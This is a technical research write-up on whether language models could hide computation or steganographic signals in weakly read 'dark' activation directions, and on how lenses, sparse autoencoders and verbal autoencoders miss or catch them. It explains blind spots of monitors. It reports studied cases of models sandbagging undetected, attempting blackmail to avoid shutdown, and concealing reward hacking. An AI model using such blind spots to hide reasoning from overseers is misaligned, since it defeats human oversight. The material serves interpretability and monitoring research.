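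## How much hidden or steganographic computation could fit

Dark content could exist at any token in a text, including filler tokens. Whether an overseer should worry about it depends on four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Findings on dark components so far |
|---|---|---|
| The dark subspace has spare room | How strong a signal could be, how much noise surrounds it and how much harm it does | Wrong dark components often barely raise average NLL, but can badly damage copying |
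| The model stores information there | A decoder that predicts something about the text from the dark component, or a swap that shows a loss of specific information | Kuleshova and colleagues' swaps imply that it holds information about particular tokens |
| Later layers compute with it | A change to the dark component that alters behaviour through a known route | The same swaps disrupt copying and context use, but the route is unclear |
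| Its encoding serves to escape an observer | A comparison of what the intended reader and the observer can recover, and a link to pressure from that observer | Cancedda, Xu and Kuleshova's team did not test this |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence about a model's features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts a feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. Near the top, changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the expected route. The difference matters because even random networks contain a lot of readable information. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024) shows that in suitable random one-layer networks, a simple readout can detect whether any two input features are both on, although nothing in the network uses that information.

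None of the six levels covers concealment, the hardest claim to establish. Classical tests for steganography compare a suspicious signal with signals known to be innocent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison can't work for language models, because no one knows what their reasoning would look like without steganography. They propose measuring a "steganographic gap" in behaviour instead. Roughly, the gap is large if a signal is much more useful to an agent that can decode it than to one that can't.

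Anwar and colleagues tested this measure on reasoning in text. If someone applied it to activations, with later layers as the intended receiver and a person using the logit lens as the observer, almost any useful dark signal would show a gap, including a harmless one that helps an attention head find a name. To establish concealment, researchers would also have to show that the signal depends on the observer, for example by comparing models trained with and without pressure from a monitor.

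### How many bits would fit

Information theory gives a rough estimate of the room available. Suppose a block writes a message along n independent directions, and everything else in those directions is Gaussian noise to the reader. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the message divided by the variance of the noise. If it is the same in every direction, the capacity in bits is

C = n × ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

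A model of width 4,096 has 205 dark directions. They could carry about 1.5 bits at an SNR of 0.01 and about 102 bits at an SNR of 1. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, which requires an SNR of about 0.12.

A stronger message does more harm because it lengthens the residual vector, which makes the final RMSNorm shrink the logits more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dark component holds about 34% of the final vector's squared length. If all of this is noise to the reader, and the original squared length is scaled to 1, a message with signal-to-noise ratio SNR adds 0.34 × SNR to it, so the logits are multiplied by 1/√(1 + 0.34 × SNR).

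| SNR in each direction | Bits per vector | Logits shrink to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 98% |
| 1 | 102 | 86% |
| 10 | 355 | 48% |

A dark message could therefore identify one token while reducing the model's confidence only slightly. The reduction could be even smaller if a later block erased the message before the end of the network, as the last layers of Llama 2 do with the large vector at BOS.

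These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The formula gives the best average rate over long coded messages. One residual vector is too short to reach that rate reliably.
- For a given variance, Gaussian noise is the hardest kind to communicate through. A reader that can predict part of the existing dark component could recover more.
- Real directions are unequal. In Qwen3-8B, two of them account for 43% of the band's variation, so a better estimate would use a separate SNR for each direction and add up the capacities.
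- The total is for one vector. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 such vectors at each layer, although they share much of their information.

The most important unknown is the SNR itself, which depends on the trained model and on what the reader can predict.

A second bound assumes limited precision instead of noise. If every coordinate lies between −R and R, and the reader can distinguish only values at least δ apart, then n coordinates can hold at most n log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits, according to Dai Shi and colleagues. With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, each coordinate has 21 distinguishable values, so 205 coordinates can hold about 900 bits. With unlimited precision there would be no limit, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine capacity.

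### Fitting more features than directions

The dark subspace is not limited to 205 features. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

Dai Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two features share one direction, one adding 1 when it is on and the other subtracting 1. The sign shows which feature is on, unless both are, in which case they cancel and the vector looks as if neither were. Suppose each is on 5% of the time, independently of the other. A reader that handles positive and negative values separately can recover about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear reader recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore miss much of the information that a feed-forward block, which is nonlinear, could use.

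Sharing directions also causes interference. If d features have directions of length one in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

For 1,000 features in 205 dark directions, the smallest possible mean squared overlap between features is about 0.0039. Suppose the overlaps are that small and ten other features are on, each with strength 1 and a random sign. A simple readout of a feature that is off will then typically be wrong by about 0.2. If 100 others are on, the typical error is 0.62, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature is on or off. The dark subspace can therefore hold many features only if few of them are on at once.

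### Why storage is not computation

The dark subspace can store information, but attention heads and feed-forward blocks have to do the computing, and their weights limit how much they can do.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute many logical ANDs at once. An AND might detect that a text mentions both a river and a bank. The number of features that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n, but for the tasks they studied, the number that n neurons can compute grows no faster than n²/log n.

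The limit comes from counting the possible tasks. Suppose one network design must be able to produce m′ ANDs in any order, with only the weights determining the order. There are m′! orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million ANDs, the minimum is about 18 million bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, n² must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′. The bound does not apply to a network built for one particular order, which may need far fewer weights.

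Even so, one neuron can help compute many ANDs. The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of features uses one neuron per pair, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a more efficient method that connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and makes it fire when at least two of them are on. To check a particular pair, a readout averages the neurons connected to both features. Other features sometimes make these neurons fire too, but the error stays small if few features are on at once.

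Training does not always find such solutions, so a network may have room for hidden computation without using it. Dai Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply the same nonlinear function separately to 100 inputs. The network did better than it would have by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest, which seemed to show that its neurons were sharing the computation. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended linear component in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed that component. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. Its neurons shared the computation only when training penalised large errors more heavily.

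### What a hidden signal has to overcome

A dark signal is useful only if one component writes it and another reads it. Both need weights that align with the dark directions, and anyone with access to the model can look for these weights, as Cancedda did for components that write there. Ordinary dark signals require the same alignment, so finding it can reveal a channel but doesn't show whether the signals it carries are a concern.

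Other signals also use this space. In the models Xu measured, the dark directions held a disproportionate share of the variance, and most of them moved the logits noticeably. A hidden message would have to be strong enough to stand out from this variation, and a message that strong could change which of the likely tokens the model chooses.

### How many steps can happen out of sight

A transformer can also perform only a limited number of steps in a row during a forward pass, the single run that produces one token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a measure of this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between points that people can interpret, such as the input text and the next token. It is based on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes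 the same function as the model.

Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions but only 12 steps in a row, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. For a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count two steps for the first layer, four for the second and three for the output, nine in total.

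Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is not practical, so they calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

These are counts of elementary operations such as additions, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. Longer texts hardly change the bound, which for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length adds only eight operations to the bound.

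The measure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a model's tokens as interpretable if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand, and if its developers have neither added other kinds of output nor made the model treat the tokens as another kind of data. The tokens still count as interpretable after ordinary later training, even if that training makes the reasoning unreadable. The paper's measure therefore captures what an architecture permits, not whether anyone can follow a particular model's reasoning.

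For a standard transformer, their estimate is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the number of tokens and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 32 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 2,624. This is not directly comparable with the Gemma figures, because the two methods allow different basic operations. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

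Both methods treat all internal activations as opaque, even those that the logit lens reads well. They therefore give an upper limit on the total computation between tokens, only some of which could involve the dark subspace.

### How latent recurrence would change the limit

In a standard transformer, only the chosen token goes back to the first layer, so whatever layer 20 writes into the dark subspace can reach only later layers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the token carries at most about 17 bits, and anyone reading the output can see the token.

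Latent recurrence removes this bottleneck by feeding internal states back into the model. In COCONUT, which Meta researchers proposed in 2024, the final hidden state can become the next input without being converted to a token. If the 32-layer example took 1,000 such steps, its depth would rise from 2,624 to about 2.6 million. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model. If a model can store activations in a permanent memory and work on them again later, its architecture sets no fixed limit on depth.

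Recurrence could also make dark components more useful for hiding computation. When a model passes information to its later steps only through text, W_U and token selection discard most of the dark component. If the model instead passes on the whole residual vector, the dark component is included, and a message could last for many steps without appearing in the text.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including ones they use only internally, and to let outsiders verify the figures. It also asks them to disclose whether their AI agents exchange internal states. Depth might not reflect these exchanges, because agents could share stored keys and values without adding many steps.

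### How much models already compute between tokens

Recent models can do a lot within these limits. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra answered every question that required a chain of up to ten lookups. It solved 55% of the ARC-AGI-2 abstract reasoning puzzles, but only 31% of the sudoku puzzles.

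The same study estimates Astra's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is very uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. For tasks with short answers, this lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19.

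It is unclear how much of this ability comes from greater depth. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models.

These results show that a model can do substantial work without visible reasoning, but not where in its activations the work happens. Most directions are not dark, and Brauer and colleagues could read many of DeepSeek V3's intermediate results with the logit lens. Astra may do most of its silent computation in directions that the unembedding reads well.

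### Hiding in text and hiding in activations

A model can also hide information in its output, through wording that looks ordinary but means something more to an intended reader. This differs from a dark signal in ways that affect both detection and learning:

| | Hidden in text | Hidden in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Who could examine it | Anyone who can read the text | Only someone with access to the model's internal states |
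| How long it lasts | As long as the text stays in the context | During the forward pass, and in stored keys and values that later tokens can read |
| How training shapes it | Gradients usually stop at each sampled token | Gradients can adjust the writer and the reader together |

Most research on steganography in language models concerns text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that transformers can, in theory, hide computation in text so well that no monitor could detect it. But *NEST* (February 2026) found that the leading models of the time could manage only the simplest forms, such as acrostics, on toy counting tasks.

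OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that the model's visible reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganography in Astra's written reasoning, but Astra could still be hiding something in its activations.

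### Whether training would favour hiding

Training could push information into the dark subspace even when no one is monitoring the model, because information stored there usually interferes less with the next prediction. This was Cancedda's original idea, and it does not require anything like an intention to deceive.

Monitoring could also create pressure to hide computation. *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* recounts findings that banning models from mentioning a particular form of cheating led them to obscure it. In principle, penalising what the logit lens reads could similarly favour directions that the lens misses.

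However, ordinary training only penalises bad predictions, and a model can prevent those without avoiding W_U. It can store information along directions that mainly affect the scores of very unlikely tokens, or erase it before the last layer. The dark subspace also makes up only 5% of the directions, and much of the rest is hard to interpret too, including most of the strongly read directions that Miyashita examined. Training that favoured hiding information from human readers could therefore succeed without using dark directions.

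A hidden code may also be hard to learn. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* reports that a small Qwen model learned, with difficulty, to encode its written reasoning on a simple task. This is weaker evidence about codes in activations, where gradients can simultaneously train the components that write and read a signal.

The case that models use the dark subspace for ordinary computation is therefore much stronger than the case that they use it for concealment. Low interference could explain why copying in Qwen3-8B depends on dark components, even without any pressure to hide from an observer. Concealment from the logit lens would need a more specific cause, such as training against that lens, and ordinary pretraining does not provide one. An overseer who relies only on the lens would still miss both ordinary and concealed signals in the dark subspace.

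## Reading weakly read directions with lenses, dictionaries and verbal descriptions

A dark component is easiest to hide from the logit lens, because the lens uses the same matrix that defines darkness. Other tools work differently, but each also turns a single residual vector, from one token at one layer, into something a person can inspect.

| Tool | What researchers prepare beforehand | What comes out for one vector |
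|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | A ranked list of vocabulary tokens |
| Tuned lens | A linear map and an offset for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction | A ranked list of vocabulary tokens |
| J-lens | A matrix for each layer that holds its average effect on the last layer | A ranked list of vocabulary tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of directions, trained to rebuild vectors from a few entries | The active entries and an unexplained remainder |
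| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models, one trained to describe a vector and the other to rebuild it from the description | A few short paragraphs of text |

### Why the logit lens and tuned lens miss dark components

In the toy case from the start, the logit lens shows v₁ and v₂ but almost nothing of the 50 units along v₃, because W_U multiplies them by only 0.01.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, transforms the vector before applying W_U:

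tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Ah + b))

The matrix A could in principle move v₃ onto v₁ and make it visible. But training adjusts A and b only to match the model's final prediction at the same token. If a dark component affects only later tokens, reading it doesn't improve the match, so training doesn't favor a tuned lens that reads it.

The same training goal makes the tuned lens rank answers above the steps that lead to them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model had to think of Mars before giving its colour, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network and moved "Mars" down the ranking. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the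 offset b, which is the same for every input.

The tuned lens's scores can still contain information that its top tokens don't show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave images to three vision-language models and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They trained simple probes to predict other facts about the image. Probes on the residual stream recovered almost all of these facts, including the colours of objects not mentioned in the question. Probes that used only the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer still recovered much of this information. But training a probe requires labelled examples, so it helps only an overseer who already knows what to look for.

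### Function vectors that work although the lenses can't decode the answer

A function vector captures how worked examples change a model's internal state. Suppose the task is to name a country's capital. A researcher averages the last token's residual vector over prompts that contain worked examples, does the same for prompts without them, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

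Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream can make the model name the capital without any examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built function vectors like v for twelve tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the logit lens could decode the right answer but the function vector failed to produce it. It was more common for the function vector to produce the right answer when the logit lens could not decode it.

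Nadaf counted steering as successful if it produced the right answer more than 10% of the time. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, it ranked the first token of the answer among its top ten in more than 10% of cases. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one.

To see whether a stronger decoder would do better, Nadaf trained a small neural network (an MLP probe) to predict the answer from the activation. Nadaf also trained a control probe on randomly shuffled answers to measure how well a probe can score without learning the task. The table gives three of the ten cases where only steering succeeded.

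| Model and task | Steering, best setting | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, capitals | 88% | 6% | 40% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first letter of a word | 96% | 5% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, first letter of a word | 100% | 8% | 91% | 35% |

The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. It scored above 80% in every model when the task was to name an object's colour, but so did the control, because there are few common colours to guess from.

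A tuned lens also failed in 13 of 14 cases (Nadaf counts 14 cases here, not ten). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nadaf's version could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, while the full method can also move information from one direction to another.

The main comparison is also uneven. The lens was applied to activations from prompts without the function vector, when the model might not have been computing the answer. Steering also counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens counted as correct only if it gave the answer's first token immediately. The steering criterion is very lenient for the first-letter task, since a wrong output can easily contain the right letter by chance.

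Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the function vector, which is a fairer test. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the lens's score on object colours rose from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama model, the score on capitals never exceeded 8%. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. If Nadaf's maximum includes that layer, the expected token was rarely among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so the model must usually have given the capital later or in a different form. Some of the gap would then come from how Nadaf scored the answers.

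None of this shows that function vectors are dark. Nadaf applied W_U to the vectors and got mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". He inferred that the vectors work through directions the unembedding doesn't read. But a vector can produce meaningless tokens while lying along strongly read directions, as many of the vectors Miyashita examined do. Measuring the function vectors' dark share would settle whether they are dark. Nadaf's study does show that an overseer who relies on the logit lens could miss an intervention that changes a model's behaviour.

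### How the J-lens follows a direction to the output

The J-lens replaces the tuned lens's trained map with a measured one. For any prompt, the Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a tiny change in each coordinate at one layer would change every coordinate at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the token where the change happens, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The lens then applies the usual final steps:

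J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

The toy case shows how the J-lens can reveal a dark direction. Block B added a tenth of the coordinate along v₃ to the one along v₁, so if we ignore normalisation, the Jacobian is

J = I + 0.1 v₁v₃ᵀ

where I is the identity. Multiplying the residual vector by J adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 units to the coordinate along v₁.

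| Direction | Coordinate | Coordinate after J | Logits in the logit lens | Logits in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| v₂ | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| v₃ | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The component along v₃ is still dark, but the J-lens includes what block B will do with it, so the tokens that v₁ promotes move up the list before block B has run.

The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally leads a model to say from how the model happens to use it in one text. However, it also hides effects that cancel across texts. Suppose block B multiplies v₃ by 0.1 in half of all texts and by −0.1 in the other half. The average is zero, so the J-lens would miss v₃, just as the logit lens does, even though v₃ has a strong effect in every text.

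Attention could produce this kind of cancellation. The dark components that support copying in Qwen3-8B may act as addresses that determine where a head attends. Changing an address changes which token the head copies, but that token differs from text to text, so the effect on any particular word should largely average out across texts. The J-lens might therefore miss the best-supported use of dark components. It also leaves out effects that appear more than 127 tokens later, because its prompts are 128 tokens long.

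The J-lens works well for many intermediate steps. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's components along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the intended answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

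The J-lens also found more of the known intermediate steps than the other two lenses on all six sets of test prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and larger on tasks such as translation. The logit lens still captured much of the same content in later layers, so it may miss little there.

### The J-space

Each vocabulary token has its own J-lens vector, a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors can together span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by how few of them a point needs:

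h_J = a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

In this formula the v_i are any k J-lens vectors, not singular directions, and k is usually at most 25.

Unlike the dark subspace, the J-space is not a linear subspace, because the sum of two points in it can lie outside it. For example, if k = 1 and the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1). The J-space also has no fixed projection matrix like P_dark, so an algorithm has to search for the few J-lens vectors that best fit each activation.

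About 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Together they explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random vectors explained.

The team computed a vector for each concept by recording the model's activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the variance in a typical concept vector lay in the J-space, but this part has a large influence on the model's output. The team then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another.

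| What they swapped | New concept among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The concept vector's part in the J-space | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

The comparison measures influence per unit of length, because the team gave all the swaps the same size. This makes the J-space part look stronger than it is in ordinary use. A part with 6.5% of the squared length has about a quarter of the total length, so equalising the sizes enlarges it almost fourfold relative to the rest.

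We should also expect directions chosen for their effect on output tokens to affect a spoken answer, so reasoning is a harder test. On two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken intermediate concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. Holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values reduced the 28% to 6%. Most of the remainder's influence therefore passes through the J-space in later layers, and an overseer who reads only one layer could miss it by reading too early.

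Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic's own models. In an external commentary on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### What a model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They excluded the tokens the model was about to output from this removal, so that any damage would come from lost reasoning and not from the model being unable to output those tokens.

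The model still wrote fluent text. It was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, classifying sentiment, judging grammar and extracting answers from a passage. It became much worse at completing analogies, translating, summarising and writing sonnets, falling well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the heaviest suppression, its accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working.

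A more targeted test shows that the same information can serve both kinds of task. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

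Sometimes the information does not appear in the J-lens at all. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a text with line breaks in roughly the right place while the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. The model must have used the line's length in both cases, so the absence of information from the J-lens does not show that the model lacks it or isn't using it.

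Not everything outside the J-space is dark. The remainder of an activation, after its J-space part is removed, holds over 90% of the variance and differs for every activation, while the dark subspace is a fixed 5% of directions. In the toy case, the J-lens vectors of tokens that v₁ favours tilt towards v₃, so a dark direction can contribute to the J-space. A strongly read direction can also lie mostly outside the J-space if no small set of tokens describes it. The published variance figures don't separate dark directions from the others, so we can't tell from them how much of the remainder is dark.

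### Using the J-lens to look for unspoken reasoning

The J-lens can reveal concepts that don't appear in a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues used a test in which an AI assistant is given emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". They then removed the J-lens directions for words that marked the scenario as artificial. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs with attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13.

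The team lists several limits:

- The lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". An experimental extension can read longer words, but a researcher has to choose them in advance.
- It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other.
- Some readouts make no sense, and in the first third of the layers most of them don't. The team can't tell whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there.
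- No one can predict in advance which tasks will use the J-space. A harmful behaviour that a model has practised enough might bypass it, as line-breaking does.

For these reasons, the team does not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect every harmful plan. The last limit matters most for hidden computation because training that rewards a hidden behaviour also gives the model practice at it.

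### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't use W_U at all. An SAE's dictionary rebuilds a residual vector h only approximately:

h = a₁f₁ + … + a_m f_m + e

The f_i are the dictionary directions, the a_i are their strengths, and e is the error, the part the SAE fails to rebuild. The formula omits the constant vector that an SAE usually also adds. An SAE doesn't use W_U, so it can learn dark directions as easily as others. The dense latents in Gemma 2 2B that track confidence are an example. But an SAE may not learn a direction whose signal is small, because training rewards it for reducing the average squared error with few active entries.

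Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They call it "dark matter", but they mean variance that an SAE fails to explain, which has nothing to do with how strongly W_U reads it. They found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector:

e ≈ Ah + b

A linear function also predicts over 90% of the variation in the error's length. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same texts as smaller ones, so adding dictionary entries doesn't simply fix the difficult cases.

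An SAE's error can be completely predictable from the activation h even when no one knows what the missing part means or whether the model uses it. Suppose an SAE learned nothing about the dark subspace and reconstructed everything else perfectly. Its error would be exactly P_dark h, which is a linear function of h.

The half of the SAE's error that a linear function cannot predict seems to differ in kind from the other half. Engels and colleagues found that it contains fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn, and suggest that the SAE itself introduces some of it. When they inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the running model, this half of the error caused a proportional share of the increase in loss. Choosing the active entries more carefully reduced this half only slightly, while using SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

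The predictable length could help an overseer notice tokens where the error is unusually large. But this check would miss a message that changed the direction of the error without changing its length.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbaliser takes an activation in place of a word in its prompt and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from the description alone.

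The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (total variance)

It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

This score doesn't require the text to be true or readable, so the team tested whether it was useful. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

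The main test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden aim. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. They then taught it to exploit these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way.

Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the fictional study was easy to find.

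The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. Its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. The layer also mattered. Descriptions from an NLA trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named specific flaws but never mentioned reward models.

NLAs also picked up suspicions of being tested that Opus 4.6 had not expressed. The team sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But in the blackmail test, they flagged fewer transcripts from the descriptions than from the model's own words. The descriptions did not mention the model's suspicion even right next to a sentence in which the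 model voiced it.

The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a text about Korean history, the NLA might name a historical source that the text never mentions. Broad themes and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than details. The NLA cannot show which part of the activation led to a claim, so even a correct description does not reveal whether the information came from a dark subspace.

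The two copies could also develop a private code, since the score rewards any text that the reconstructor can decode. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. This test could miss a code that carried only a tiny part of the information, because losing it would barely change the score.

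### Why a good reconstruction can miss a small signal

The same weakness applies to any small component of the activation. If a component holds 0.1% of the variance and varies independently of the rest, leaving it out of the description lowers the score by only 0.001, for example from 0.800 to 0.799. The rest of the unexplained variance is then 200 times as large as the missing component.

Small components can matter, such as the roughly 0.11% of the squared length of DINOv2's register vectors that can vary between images. Sink tokens in language models pose a similar problem, because a tool could reproduce only the spike and still get an excellent score on them.

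Giving every direction equal weight would not solve this, because a single direction in a model of width 4,096 would then count for even less, 0.024% of the total. Gurnee and colleagues tried a similar weighting in an experimental tool that describes activations with short phrases. The tool explained 31% of the rescaled variance in Haiku 4.5.

A signal this small can carry little information at one token. If it is spread over the dark subspace of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the existing dark component, with about 34% of the squared length, acts as noise, the capacity formula from the previous section gives about 0.4 bits per vector. That is far too little to identify a word, but several tokens together could carry a yes-or-no signal, such as whether the model has classified its input as a test.

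## Testing whether dark components do hidden work: interventions, controls and an audit procedure

A lens or a dictionary can show what a dark component contains, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, a researcher has to change the component while the model runs and observe the effect. But a careless change can break the model for reasons unrelated to anything the component was doing.

### Removing, swapping and scaling

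Removing the dark component means replacing it with zero or with its average over many texts. If nothing changes, the component wasn't necessary for those texts. If something changes, the cause could be lost information, but it could also be a broken attention sink, a change in how RMSNorm scales the logits, or an input unlike any the later blocks received in training.

Swapping, usually called activation patching, replaces the component with one from another text and gives more specific evidence. If we insert the dark component from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum and the model answers "Paris", the component carried something about the landmark. We learn much less if the model merely fails.

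Scaling a component shows whether a larger component has a larger effect, but it also changes the balance between the dark and visible parts. Kuleshova and colleagues' scaling results are therefore weaker evidence than their swaps.

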